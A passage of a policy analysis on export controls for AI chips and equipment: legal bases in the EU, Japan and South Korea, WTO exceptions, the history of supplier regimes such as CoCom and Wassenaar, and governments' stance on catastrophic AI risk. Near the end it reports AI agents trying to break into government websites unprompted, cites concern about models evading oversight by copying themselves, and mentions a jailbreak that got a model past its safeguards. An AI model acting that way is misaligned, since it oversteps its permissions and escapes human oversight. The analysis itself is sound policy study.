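If the Canadian laboratory already has the machine and only needs an engineer to repair it, the exporting government would need a services control. If the laboratory buys a tool that isn't on a control list, the government would need a catch-all control. In all three countries, both kinds of control require a link to weapons.

The EU regulation shows how narrow they are. A government can demand a licence for an unlisted item if the item may be intended for:

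- chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or missiles that can carry them;
- a military use in a country under an arms embargo;
- parts for military goods that someone exported illegally.

The rules on technical assistance, which includes repair, maintenance and training, use the same list of purposes. They also exempt help given in certain close partner countries, as well as the minimum work needed to install, run, maintain or repair a machine that the government has licensed for export. A Dutch engineer could therefore service the Canadian machine without a licence.

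Member states may apply a stricter version of the catch-all rule, under which an exporter who merely has grounds for suspicion must apply for a licence. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026), 15 member states and part of Belgium had done so by May 2026, but the Netherlands had not. Adopting the stricter version wouldn't solve the problem, because the exporter would still have to suspect one of the listed weapons uses.

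In January 2025, an amendment published in the Staatscourant widened the legal basis of the Dutch chip regulation by adding a clause of the Strategic Services Act. But the regulation still prohibits only the unlicensed export of equipment, software and technology, and doesn't create a general licence requirement for engineers' work.

The United States had a similar rule on services until October 2022. Americans needed a licence to help with weapons of mass destruction, even when they used no American goods. The Commerce Department then widened the rule without asking Congress for a new law. It announced that helping to make advanced chips in China "could involve" support for such weapons, so that help needed a licence too. According to CSIS, the allies have not adopted this interpretation.

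The allies could adopt Washington's interpretation, but it would do little for AI safety. It assumes that China might use advanced chips to develop weapons of mass destruction. A Canadian laboratory building a general-purpose assistant does not plan to develop such weapons, and neither does a careful Chinese one. The interpretation would help a government that wants to restrict China for military reasons, but it would not address the risk of AI accidents.

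The misuse argument fits the existing controls somewhat better. If a government learned that a customer wanted computing equipment to train a model for designing pathogens, it could treat the equipment as intended for biological weapons. But a developer who publishes a general model and merely fails to prevent its misuse has no such purpose. The words "may be intended" allow for uncertainty about the buyer's plans, but they don't make the buyer responsible for what strangers later do with the model.

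European law already contains two exceptions to the focus on weapons, which show that legislators can write controls around other kinds of harm. The first is the EU's catch-all control on surveillance technology, which applies when a buyer may use the technology for internal repression or serious human rights violations. The EU created it outside the multilateral regimes, and as of March 2025 CSIS described it as untested. The second lets Estonia require a licence for brokering unlisted goods (arranging their sale between two foreign countries) when public security or human rights make the goods strategic.

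### Would the refusal survive at the WTO?

Canada could complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO) even if the refusal was lawful in the exporting country. Article XI of the WTO's main treaty on goods, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), generally bars countries from restricting exports except through taxes. Refusing a licence restricts exports, so the exporting country would need an exception.

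Governments usually defend chip controls with the security exception in Article XXI. It lets a country take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, but only if the action relates to nuclear materials, relates to arms or goods that supply a military establishment, or is taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". A separate clause covers obligations under the UN Charter.

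WTO panels disagree with the long-held American position that each country alone may judge whether the exception applies. In *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), a panel decided for itself whether there was an emergency, which it described in terms of armed conflict, heightened tension or general instability. It accepted Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian goods because relations between the two countries had clearly become an emergency. In 2022 other panels rejected the American defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium because they found no serious enough international emergency.

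On that approach, the refusal would probably fail under Article XXI. The Canadian laboratory is civilian, the tool is not nuclear material, and the exporting country has no dispute with Canada. The exporting government could argue that the model creates an emergency, but the treaty refers to an emergency "in international relations", and a technical danger in a friendly country doesn't become one until governments are in serious conflict over it. A refusal aimed at a Chinese military supplier would be much easier to defend.

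Article XX(b) looks more promising, because it covers measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health" and doesn't require a war or a military buyer. In *EC – Asbestos* (2001), Canada's challenge to a French ban, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that a country may choose its own level of protection, needn't quantify the risk, and may rely on a respected scientific opinion that most experts don't share. That would help a government worried about AI, since experts disagree widely. But scientists had already shown that asbestos kills people. A panel might accept a minority view about the size of a danger and still want better proof that the danger exists.

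The government would also have to show that the refusal was necessary. Panels consider how much a measure contributes to its goal and whether something less restrictive would work as well. In 2011 a panel rejected China's claim that limits on exports of coke and other raw materials protected its people from pollution, because China had not shown that the limits made a real difference. Canada could argue that its laboratory would buy a tool elsewhere or rent computing power, so refusing would make little difference. Canada could also offer inspections or a limit on the size of the training run, and the government would need a good reason to prefer a flat refusal.

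Even a necessary measure fails if the government applies it unfairly. Article XX forbids "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination" between countries where the same conditions prevail. In 2007, the Appellate Body accepted that Brazil's ban on imported retreaded tyres could protect health, because piles of old tyres breed disease-carrying mosquitoes. But Brazil failed the discrimination test because it had exempted its partners in the South American trade bloc Mercosur.

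Dutch ministers would face the same difficulty if they refused the Canadian laboratory but kept sending machines to TSMC, which makes chips for American companies training larger models. They would have to show that the American companies were safer, for instance because they had passed tests that the Canadian laboratory had failed. A safety-based control must therefore treat allies consistently to qualify under Article XX(b). Governments would naturally defend a control based on military rivalry under Article XXI, which is partly meant to let them treat friends and adversaries differently.

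In practice, the WTO is slow and its rulings are hard to enforce. The Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019, although the EU, Japan and Canada take part in a substitute arrangement. South Korea challenged Japan's 2019 controls on chipmaking chemicals but withdrew the case in 2023, before a panel ruled, when the two governments repaired their relations. The Canadian laboratory would probably get its machine sooner through diplomacy than through a WTO ruling.

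### What a new law or treaty would have to supply

The simplest improvement would be to name catastrophic AI risk as a reason for export controls. Officials would then not have to present an AI accident as a threat to peace or an AI laboratory as a possible weapons maker. The law would also need a trigger that doesn't depend on the buyer's intent. For example, it could require a licence when equipment or services will support a training run above a stated size and the developer has not passed an agreed safety assessment.

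An export control law based on AI safety would have to cover repairs, software updates and rented computing as well as goods. It would also need a body that can assess AI models, because licensing officers know much more about missiles and chemicals than about AI. Its standards would have to apply to domestic AI laboratories too, both for safety and to defend against a discrimination claim at the WTO.

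A treaty could bring some of this into force without entirely new legislation:

- **In the EU**, the Commission can update the common control list to reflect commitments that member states accept under international treaties. A new catch-all control or services control would still need the approval of the European Parliament and the member states' governments.
- **In Japan**, another paragraph of Article 48 allows the government to require approval for exports in order to meet treaty obligations. That would avoid much of the argument over whether an accident threatens international peace.
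- **In South Korea**, a treaty would meet Article 19's requirement for multilateral cooperation, and Article 5 separately allows trade restrictions that carry out treaty obligations on peace and security.

The treaty would have to state actual obligations. The undisclosed understanding of January 2023 between the United States, the Netherlands and Japan could guide ministers, but an exporter can't check a licence refusal against unpublished terms. Members could also agree not to challenge one another's licence refusals at the WTO when those are made on safety grounds, though countries outside the treaty would keep their right to complain.

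A binding UN Security Council resolution would solve more of these problems. Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, already requires every country to control exports that could help spread nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A similar resolution on dangerous AI would declare it a threat to international peace, which would satisfy the wording of Japan's law. GATT Article XXI also exempts action that countries take under the UN Charter to maintain peace. But the United States, China and Russia could each veto such a resolution.

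## Do supplier regimes aimed at no one country last longer?

Governments have mostly coordinated export controls through supplier regimes, which are informal arrangements among countries that make a sensitive technology. They have seldom waited for a new treaty or a UN resolution. The members of a regime agree on a list of items, and each then requires export licences for those items under its own law, though no international court can make it do so.

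A chip control based on AI safety would be target-neutral, meaning it would not name any country. The main precedents are four target-neutral regimes that still exist and an earlier one, CoCom, which targeted the Soviet bloc and closed soon after the Soviet Union collapsed. This is weak evidence that target-neutral regimes last longer, because the cases are few, they differ in more than neutrality, and the four survivors have lasted partly by requiring less of their members.

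### CoCom and the Soviet bloc

The United States persuaded its NATO allies to set up CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, in 1949 and 1950. It met in Paris, had no treaty, and eventually had 17 members, including Japan and the Netherlands. Members had to agree unanimously on the list of restricted items and on exceptions, so any member could veto another's sale of a listed item to a communist country. None of the later regimes gives its members this veto.

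Fischer describes the conditions as favourable. After the Second World War the allies depended on American aid and shared an ideology. By one estimate, American companies and government agencies were the source of about 70 percent of the world's most advanced technology in the 1970s. But Britain and West Germany pressed for more trade with the East, and the Soviet Union still obtained Western computers, semiconductors and lasers.

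The allies disagreed about China too. In 1952, during the Korean War, they created a separate committee, CHINCOM, with stricter controls on China than CoCom had on the Soviet bloc. The stricter controls lost allied support after five years. Britain, France and the United States could not agree on how strict the controls should be, and in 1957 the members folded CHINCOM into CoCom. The United States kept tougher rules by itself until the 1970s.

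The worst quarrel came in 1982, over a pipeline that was to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan barred American firms from supplying equipment for the pipeline. In June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to European firms that built turbines from American designs. Pipeline equipment was not on CoCom's list, so the United States was acting alone. It claimed authority over foreign goods in much the same way as it does today under the Foreign Direct Product Rule.

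European governments refused to accept this. Britain barred several companies from obeying the American order, and France ordered its firms to deliver. A court in The Hague told Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of an American company, to ship the seismic sensors it had sold for use in the Soviet Union. The court held that the United States had no right under international law to regulate the sale. Reagan lifted the sanctions in November 1982, after talks on a common approach to East-West trade, and the pipeline went ahead.

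CoCom survived the dispute, and in 1984 its members agreed on new controls for computers. The allies had objected when the United States extended the embargo unilaterally, but they still accepted the list they had negotiated together.

The next crisis was about enforcement. Between 1982 and 1984, Toshiba Machine of Japan shipped large computer-controlled milling machines to a Leningrad shipyard, with false papers describing simpler models. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the controllers. The machines could make quieter submarine propellers. A former employee of a trading company involved in the sale reported it to CoCom in 1985, but CoCom had no inspectors of its own. Japan's trade ministry questioned Toshiba Machine and at first accepted its denial.

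The affair became public in 1987, and members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio outside the Capitol. In 1988 Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years. The damage to Western security is still disputed, since Soviet submarines had been getting quieter before the machines arrived. Norwegian investigators also reported that firms in other member countries, including France, had made similar sales. The members had all formally accepted the same rules but enforced them very differently.

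### Did the end of the rivalry end CoCom?

CoCom very probably closed mainly because the Cold War ended. It had survived both crises of the 1980s. Then, as Eastern Europe's communist governments fell, its members cut its control list sharply in 1990 and 1991. By 1993 they wanted to trade with Russia and help its reforms, which was hard to do while keeping an embargo against it. They dissolved CoCom on 31 March 1994.

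After COCOM ended, though, its former members kept controlling most of the same goods through national rules until 1996, when they and other countries, including Russia, founded the Wassenaar Arrangement. Richard Cupitt and Suzette Grillot, in *COCOM Is Dead, Long Live COCOM* (1997), argued that cooperation among the members had persisted after the Soviet threat faded because they shared an identity as liberal states. The members did give up their veto over one another's sales and the assumption that they would refuse to sell to a particular group of countries.

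CoCom's history suggests that if the rivalry with China eased in the same way, the allies would probably keep requiring licences for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment but grant many more of them. Someone who cares about whether AI is safe, rather than which country builds it, would find that acceptable only if the licences came with safety conditions.

CoCom lasted 44 years, and only one of the four other regimes, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, has lasted longer so far. The better evidence that neutrality helps a regime last is that three of the four were founded before the Cold War ended and continued after it.

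### Four regimes that name no country

All four regimes decide by consensus, so a single member can block a change to the list. Each government makes its own licensing decisions.

| Regime | What led to it | Members | Treaty behind it | Condition in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) | India's first nuclear test, 1974 | 48 governments, including Russia and China | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Still updating its lists; divided over admitting India |
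| Australia Group, 1985 | Iraq's use of chemical weapons against Iran | 42 countries and the EU; neither Russia nor China | Conventions banning chemical and biological weapons | Still tightening its lists |
| Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), 1987 | Worry among the G7 countries about missiles that could carry weapons of mass destruction | 35 countries, including Russia | None | Still operating, with few visible changes |
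| Wassenaar Arrangement, 1996 | The end of CoCom | 42 countries, including Russia but not China | None | Small updates pass; controls on new technologies stall |

Canada had supplied India with nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and India's 1974 nuclear test showed that a buyer could use such help to make weapons. Seven supplier countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), in 1974 according to Fischer and in 1975 according to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict. The Soviet Union was one of the seven, so the group never depended on the division between East and West. The Australia Group has a similar origin, since Western companies, many of them German, had helped Iraq build its chemical weapons programme.

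These two regimes and the MTCR survived the Soviet collapse because the dangers they dealt with remained. Inspectors found a secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, and in 1992 the NSG added a list of goods with both nuclear and ordinary uses. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* cites the political scientist Arthur Stein's view that regimes last as long as the interests behind them do. On that view, a rule aimed at no one country lasts longer only if it deals with a danger that lasts longer. An AI safety rationale could meet that test, because people could still lose control of an AI system even if relations between Washington and Beijing improved.

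Some neutral arrangements fail, however, and looking only at the survivors hides this. In 1991 the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, who sold most of the world's weapons, began talks on restraining arms sales to the Middle East and agreed on guidelines that autumn. China stopped taking part after the United States decided in September 1992 to sell 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan, and the talks collapsed. The guidelines singled out no buyer, but the trade was lucrative and the suppliers had a serious quarrel about something else, and both are true of chips today.

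### What membership without agreement looks like

Wassenaar, the regime that covers chipmaking equipment, is the closest to a warning. Its founding document states that it "will not be directed against any state or group of states" (CSIS's survey of allied law). Membership is open in principle to any country that makes arms or related goods and meets certain standards, including effective export controls and adherence to nonproliferation norms (NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*). This allowed Russia, which could hardly have joined a regime like CoCom, to join at the start.

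Russia now uses Wassenaar's consensus rule against the other members. According to *Export Controls Beyond Security* (Mariani, 2026), Russia has frequently vetoed controls on technologies relevant to its armed forces since 2022, the year it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It has also reportedly used the members' exchange of information to gather intelligence. Wassenaar's discussions are confidential, so accounts of individual vetoes come from other governments and people they have briefed. But the blockage is hard to doubt, because Western governments have gone to great trouble to work around it.

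The other members can't expel Russia either, because Wassenaar has no expulsion procedure and creating one would need Russia's consent, according to CSIS. Trying to force Russia out might also drive away other members. Even before the war, adding a technology could take up to three years, with one main meeting a year.

Wassenaar still partly works, however. In December 2025 its members agreed to update several entries, including those on lasers, cameras and seabed surveying equipment, and to remove some temperature sensors and underwater lighting systems that no longer had military significance, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). Japan chaired the 2025 meeting, South Korea took over for 2026, and the Netherlands chairs the group of technical experts, so all three chip allies have a stake in keeping the arrangement going.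 The members were due to meet again in Vienna in December 2026, on its thirtieth anniversary.

Members of the supplier regimes can still agree on some changes, and they seem to agree more easily when they want to relax outdated controls. The EU copies the regimes' decisions into its own law, and National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) explains that the regimes' latest changes mostly relaxed existing limits. For instance, exporters of common industrial lasers now need a licence only above 2 kilowatts instead of 1, and makers of rechargeable battery cells only above 500 watt-hours per kilogram instead of 350.

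The Australia Group, by contrast, tightened its rules on automated machines that build chains of DNA and RNA, which someone could use to make a dangerous virus. The rules used to cover machines that could build a continuous chain of more than 1,500 bases, the units of genetic code, but the limit is now 500. The Australia Group is also target-neutral and decides by consensus, but Russia is not a member. Nearly every government has also renounced biological weapons, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from Russia's absence. It does show that a target-neutral rule doesn't require open membership. A chip regime could offer equal terms to every buyer while letting only a few supplier countries write the list.

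### India's exemption from the nuclear rules

The NSG has a stronger foundation than Wassenaar, but its members still set aside one of their main rules for India, a country they favoured. They had agreed in 1992 not to sell nuclear goods to a country without recognised nuclear-weapon status unless it accepted international inspections of all its nuclear facilities. India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had tested more nuclear weapons in 1998 and kept its military facilities closed to inspectors.

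The United States wanted a strategic partnership with India and agreed to a civilian nuclear deal, which needed an exemption from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules. Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland were sceptical, but after heavy American lobbying the whole group approved the exemption in September 2008. India promised to separate its civilian and military nuclear facilities, open the civilian ones to inspectors and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests.

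Defenders of the exemption can point out that it brought more of India's reactors under inspection, and that India had a good record of not passing weapons technology to others. Critics answer that the group made an exception for the country whose test had led to the group's creation. China went on to build more reactors in Pakistan, another nuclear power outside the treaty, and claimed that an older agreement covered them. Since 2016, China has also opposed India's application to join the group, insisting on common criteria for countries outside the treaty.

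The NSG survived all this without losing any members. But its rule became less neutral, because a buyer's friendship with Washington had mattered more than the condition written into the guidelines. If a chip regime required countries to accept inspections before buying advanced chips, an important ally would probably ask for a similar exemption sooner or later.

### Do the regimes change what countries export?

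Researchers have little good data on how much these regimes change exports. Customs records don't separate a controlled pump from an uncontrolled one, and companies often don't apply for licences they expect to be refused. The countries that join are also the most likely to have restricted these exports anyway, so comparing members with non-members would exaggerate the effect of joining. Most research therefore relies on case histories.

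*Containing Missile Proliferation* (2003), by the political scientist Dinshaw Mistry, finds that supply controls, together with American pressure, helped to stop or slow missile programmes in countries such as Argentina, Brazil and South Africa. They did much less to countries with a strong reason to continue, including North Korea, Iran and Pakistan. The clearest success was against Argentina's Condor II missile, whose designers relied on European companies. Argentina gave it up in the early 1990s as foreign supplies dwindled and the United States pressed for its cancellation.

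The nuclear evidence is weaker still. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), R. Scott Kemp used the history of the gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium, to argue that many countries could build a basic version without foreign help. He concluded that restricted supply can't be the main reason so few countries have nuclear weapons, and that more depends on whether governments want them. Buyers also got around the regime. The Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan's smuggling network had centrifuge parts for Libya made at a factory in Malaysia, which was not an NSG member.

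Members don't always keep one another informed either. In 2002 the US General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, found that regime members, including the United States, were not sharing complete and timely information about their licensing decisions. Without that information, a company refused in one country can try another, and nobody can properly judge whether the regime works.

Trade figures at least show how different a licensing regime is from an embargo. EU countries authorised €77.6 billion of dual-use exports in 2024, up from €71 billion the year before, according to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU’s continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026). Most of this trade is legitimate, and licensing is meant to catch the rare dangerous sale. By comparison, Mariani credits EU controls on exports to one country, Russia, with cutting trade flows by 54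 percent from their 2021 level. Other sanctions and companies' own decisions to leave Russia probably account for some of that drop.

Kemp's centrifuge argument matters less for AI chips than Mistry's missile cases do. EUV machines are much harder to copy than basic centrifuges, so withholding them should have more effect than withholding most nuclear goods. But China is much more like the determined countries in Mistry's study than like Argentina.

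### "Wassenaar minus one"

Since Russia can block new entries, the other members have begun to adopt the same controls, each under its own law. People call this practice "Wassenaar minus one". It has no headquarters, founding document or official list of participants.

The practice spread quickly in 2024. France restricted quantum computers and advanced semiconductor technology in February, followed by the United Kingdom, Canada, Italy, Spain, Australia and others. On 6 September the United States rewarded such controls with a licence exception for 24 technologies, which lets exporters ship an item without an individual licence to a country that controls the same item in an equivalent way. By the time CSIS described the scheme, nine European countries, Japan and Australia had introduced or announced such controls, but South Korea had not.

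European officials worried about gaps between national lists. Because goods move freely within the EU, a company could send a machine from a country that controlled it to one that didn't, and export it from there. But the European Commission can add an item to the common EU list only when member states have accepted a matching commitment, and those commitments had normally come from consensus decisions in one of the regimes.

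The EU countries got around the blocked Wassenaar Arrangement by using their membership of it as the legal basis for new controls, although Wassenaar as a whole had not agreed to them. According to the preamble to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), the member states told the Commission on 23 May 2025 that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", to control more items. The regulation added those items to the EU list that November.

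Officials put the new entries in a separate "500 series", which includes quantum computers, very powerful chips, and lithography and etching equipment. The United Kingdom adopted similar entries on 16 December 2025, according to *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025), a summary by the law firm Pillsbury.

The EU then repeated the procedure. Its members accepted a second set of commitments in April 2026, and the enlarged list took effect on 20 November. Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026) expects Norway, which is outside the EU, to follow. The new entries go further into AI hardware than before:

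- Chips for data centres now need a licence at lower levels of computing power if they pack that power into a small area. The 2025 entry covered only chips that scored at least 6,000 on a scale called Total Processing Performance. The 2026 entry starts at 1,600 for chips with at least 5.92 points per square millimetre.
- Four kinds of equipment used with EUV lithography also need a licence, including tools that inspect the patterned masks and tools that apply and develop the light-sensitive coating.
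- So do certain machines for cleaning wafers and for depositing films of molybdenum or ruthenium.

The United States also used the figures of 1,600 and 5.92 in its October 2023 chip rule, which it wrote with China in mind. The European version applies them to every destination outside the EU. A rule aimed at a rival can therefore be reworded to single out no country, with almost no change to its technical content. Governments then distinguish friends from rivals mostly through licensing. The EU's general authorisation for exports to close partners covers the United States and Japan, for example, but not South Korea or Taiwan.

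South Korea's position is harder to interpret. Yulchon attributes South Korea's September 2026 additions to the four regimes, but the EU treats its own chip entries as commitments made outside the regimes' consensus. The two lists may cover different items, but if they cover the same goods, South Korea has in effect joined "Wassenaar minus one" without saying so.

### How durable is the workaround?

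Controls on the EU's common list are harder to abandon than the national rules they replace. A Dutch minister can withdraw a Dutch regulation, but a licence requirement on the common list binds all 27 countries until the Commission changes it. Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* adds that acting through the EU is meant to keep individual countries from facing outside pressure alone, as the Netherlands did over ASML. This could protect them against pressure from Beijing as well as Washington.

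But "Wassenaar minus one" has coordinated only its members' control lists, and each government still decides who gets a licence. The Dutch government could keep every item on its list and still approve more sales to China, or refuse them all. Members also don't have to tell each other when they refuse a licence, or consult each other before approving a sale that another member has refused.

A formal new regime could fix this, but CSIS reports two objections. European governments fear that China would see it as a provocation, and many countries' laws refer to Wassenaar's lists, so replacing Wassenaar could disrupt controls unrelated to chips. The informal practice has the advantage that no country has to leave an existing regime. But it is less than three years old, so it is too early to tell whether it would survive a change in American policy or a serious dispute among its participants.

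### Do AI chips meet the conditions for a lasting regime?

The regimes with the best records address a danger that nearly every government condemns, interfere with little valuable trade, and have members who can agree on which items are dangerous. AI chips meet the third condition fairly well but the first two badly.

Almost every country has joined the treaties against chemical and biological weapons, and all but a few have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An official who blocks a sale of nerve gas ingredients is enforcing a ban that the buyer's own government has usually accepted. No treaty bans training a dangerous AI model, and most governments want more AI computing power. The MTCR and Wassenaar have survived without treaties of their own, but the MTCR still benefits from the taboo against the weapons that the missiles it controls might carry. Wassenaar, which deals mainly with ordinary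 arms and dual-use technology, has the weakest common purpose of the four regimes and the most trouble agreeing on new controls.

Governments worried about misuse, such as terrorists using AI to make a pathogen, could justify chip controls by appealing to the existing taboo and ban on biological weapons, much as the Australia Group does with DNA synthesisers. The link is weaker for chips, since a synthesiser makes the dangerous material while a chip only runs a model that might explain how to make it. Governments worried about losing control of AI have no existing taboo to appeal to, and would have to condemn something that the leading American companies are openly trying to build.

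The commercial stakes are also much larger than usual. The dual-use exports that EU countries authorised in 2024 made up 3 percent of the EU's goods exports to the rest of the world, and those sales went ahead. Chip controls threaten a far larger share of some companies' sales, as ASML's DUV business in China shows. CHINCOM and the pipeline dispute both suggest that allies resist most when a strict American policy threatens trade they value. A safety rule that allowed inspected sales would threaten less trade than a ban, which is a practical argument for neutrality.

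Chips meet the third condition better than expected. The EU, the United Kingdom and others already control many of the same chips and tools, using thresholds that engineers can measure. But while a chemical's toxicity has not changed since 1985, better algorithms can make a threshold for computing power outdated in less than the three years Wassenaar can take to add an item. A chip regime would need a small group to revise it every year, and probably a way to outvote a single objector.

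A chip regime would at least need fewer members than the NSG, given how few suppliers Belfield counted. Taiwan would be one of them, but it is outside all four regimes because most countries don't recognise it as a state. It already follows Wassenaar's lists voluntarily, and an informal arrangement could include it more easily than a formal one.

Deciding whether to admit China to a chip regime would be harder if it became a major supplier of chipmaking machines. The NSG includes Russia and China because buyers could easily turn to them for nuclear goods if they were outside it. A chip regime without China would eventually have the same gap, but admitting China might give it a veto like the one Russia has in Wassenaar.

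### The American role in every case

The United States supported all five arrangements, so we can't tell from their history how much neutrality helped them last and how much American power did. It created CoCom, helped found the NSG and the MTCR, backed the Australia Group from the beginning and led the negotiations that produced Wassenaar. No major supplier regime has lasted for decades while the United States opposed it or was indifferent to it.

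American power both strengthened and weakened supplier regimes. It held CoCom together, but it also caused CoCom's worst quarrel when Washington used it without the allies' consent. In 2008, Washington used it to persuade the NSG to weaken its own rule. Coordination can depend heavily on Washington even when the allies have strong reasons of their own. For example, SIPRI reports that Western countries' arms embargoes on Russia became less coordinated during 2025 because of a change in US policy.

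Neutral wording would thus protect chip controls better against a thaw with China than against a loss of interest in Washington. If the Americans stopped pressing, the Dutch and Japanese governments would need their own reasons to keep blocking profitable sales. The Australia Group is the most encouraging precedent, because Australia proposed it and many members had seen their own companies' exports end up in Iraqi weapons. No comparable AI disaster has yet given these allies such a reason.

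## How seriously do these governments take catastrophic AI risk?

The Dutch, Japanese and Korean governments would keep chip controls for safety reasons only if they worried about catastrophic AI risk themselves. All three have said in writing that they do, but their budgets and laws are better evidence. A government can sign a statement without giving anything up, whereas money for safety has to come out of another programme, and a law imposes duties on companies that can complain about them.

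### What they have signed

In November 2023 all three governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, which came out of a British summit on AI safety. It says that the most capable models have the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". China and the United States also signed it, which suggests that it required little of its signatories.

Japan led a parallel effort that year, the Hiroshima AI Process, as chair of the G7, the group of large rich democracies. It produced a code of conduct for AI developers in October 2023. The code asks companies to check whether their models could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, copy themselves, or train other models. The code is voluntary, and companies that ignore it face no penalty. Since 2025, companies have been able to publish reports on their practices.

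South Korea and Britain co-hosted the next AI safety summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including Samsung and the Korean internet firm Naver, promised to define what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. Ministers from 27 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, signed a statement that names two severe dangers. A model could help people outside governments get chemical or biological weapons, or it could evade human oversight, for instance by copying itself without permission.

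Officially, all three governments accept both the misuse and the loss-of-control versions of the safety argument. The ministers in Seoul wanted to work out thresholds for severe risk in time for the Paris summit of February 2025, but that summit ended without any.

### Why the military AI summits are about something else

The Netherlands and South Korea also started a series of summits on military AI, known as REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain). The first took place in The Hague in February 2023 and the second in Seoul in September 2024. The Dutch government's international AI strategy of July 2026, *De Nederlandse Internationale AI-Strategie*, still presents the series as a Dutch contribution to international security.

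REAIM deals with how armed forces should use AI. It typically covers whether a commander understands a targeting system's advice, who is responsible when the system picks the wrong target, and how to stay within the laws of war. The participating governments mostly want to have such systems and for them to work well. They could follow every REAIM principle without limiting the training of any AI model.

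REAIM overlaps somewhat with catastrophic risk. Under the document agreed in Seoul in 2024, states should keep humans in control of decisions about using nuclear weapons and prevent AI from helping terrorists acquire weapons of mass destruction. But REAIM includes little about a civilian laboratory losing control of a model, so it is at best weak evidence that the Dutch and Korean governments fear that.

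### How they reacted to the events of 2026

Japan's government reacted fastest, mainly to the danger of hacking. In the spring Anthropic gave a few organisations access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security holes in software. On 12 May Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told her ministers to prepare defences as soon as possible, and cybersecurity minister Hisashi Matsumoto said Japan had to prevent attackers from abusing the model (Jiji Press' *Japan's Takaichi Urges Govt to Take Cybersecurity Measures*). Within a week the government had a package to protect 15 infrastructure sectors (Jiji Press' *Japan Raises Concerns over Advanced AI, Urges Measures*).

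In June, Japan published a draft revision of its national AI plan, only six months after adopting the original. The draft gives the country's AI Safety Institute a larger role in evaluating advanced models (Computer Weekly's *Japan revises AI strategy amid frontier AI threats*, 2026). After hackers hit dozens of businesses in the autumn, Takaichi called an emergency meeting of ministers (Japan Today's *Takaichi vows swift response to wave of cyberattacks*). The resulting package of 6 November includes AI and cyber rescue teams (ABC News' *Japan announces emergency cybersecurity package following a wave of attacks*, 2026).

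These measures show real concern about misuse, but they aim to make Japan harder to attack, and none would stop anyone from building a model like Mythos. Jiji Press' *Responding to Mythos "Race Against Time"* noted in May that Japan's three largest banks were trying to get access to the model.

Days after Amodei's September essay, South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, responded to the laboratories' calls for a slowdown by writing that Korea "cannot afford" to slow down. He argued that a leading country can adjust its pace, unlike one that is still catching up, and warned that countries without frontier models could fall behind in industry, national security and growth. He also said that work on safety should keep up with development, according to The Korea Times' *Korea cannot afford to slow down AI development* (2026). His argument allows safety tests but rules out a limit that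 would keep Korea behind.

Dutch politicians have discussed loss of control more openly. In September Laurens Dassen, the Volt leader who had earlier questioned ministers about ASML, tried to raise new AI rules during the yearly budget debate. Other members mostly joked about Prime Minister Rob Jetten's use of AI to write social media posts. But Henri Bontenbal, leader of the Christian Democrats, offered to support a separate debate and backed Dassen's proposal for an AI safety institute, possibly shared with Germany and France (ANP's *Dassen krijgt bij Bontenbal steun voor regels voor AI*).

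The following week, news emerged that OpenAI's agents had tried to break into US government websites without being told to. Dassen told the Dutch current affairs programme EenVandaag that the cabinet showed too little urgency, and that models already beyond anyone's control needed a "breathing space" (*AI doet steeds meer uit zichzelf*).

The Dutch cabinet has not taken up that idea. In June a parliamentary committee asked what the cabinet would do if AI became smarter than people, and where it would stop further development. Aerdts (2026), the state secretary for the digital economy, replied in *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* that there is no limit at which AI development is banned. She expected AI to improve step by step, and said the cabinet preferred to follow events closely rather than plan for one scenario.

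The July strategy comes closer to the loss-of-control argument, because it lists systems that "behave unpredictably" among the risks and cites the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review of the evidence. But when the cabinet announced its new national vision on AI after the summer's incidents, it listed the more familiar worries of cyberattacks, disinformation and dependence on a few foreign companies (Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet kiest voor AI die Nederland vooruithelpt* (2026)).

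### When an American AI control hit the allies

In June 2026 the United States applied an export control to AI models themselves, and on 12 June Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5, for all users, including Dutch and Korean ones. Aerdts told the Dutch parliament that Washington had given the cabinet no warning (*Beantwoording Kamervragen over het wereldwijd uitschakelen van Anthropic's Fable- en Mythos-modellen*, 2026). The members who raised the matter wrote that a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards, had prompted the decision, and Aerdts did not dispute this. If they were right, the United States imposed the control for a safety reason.

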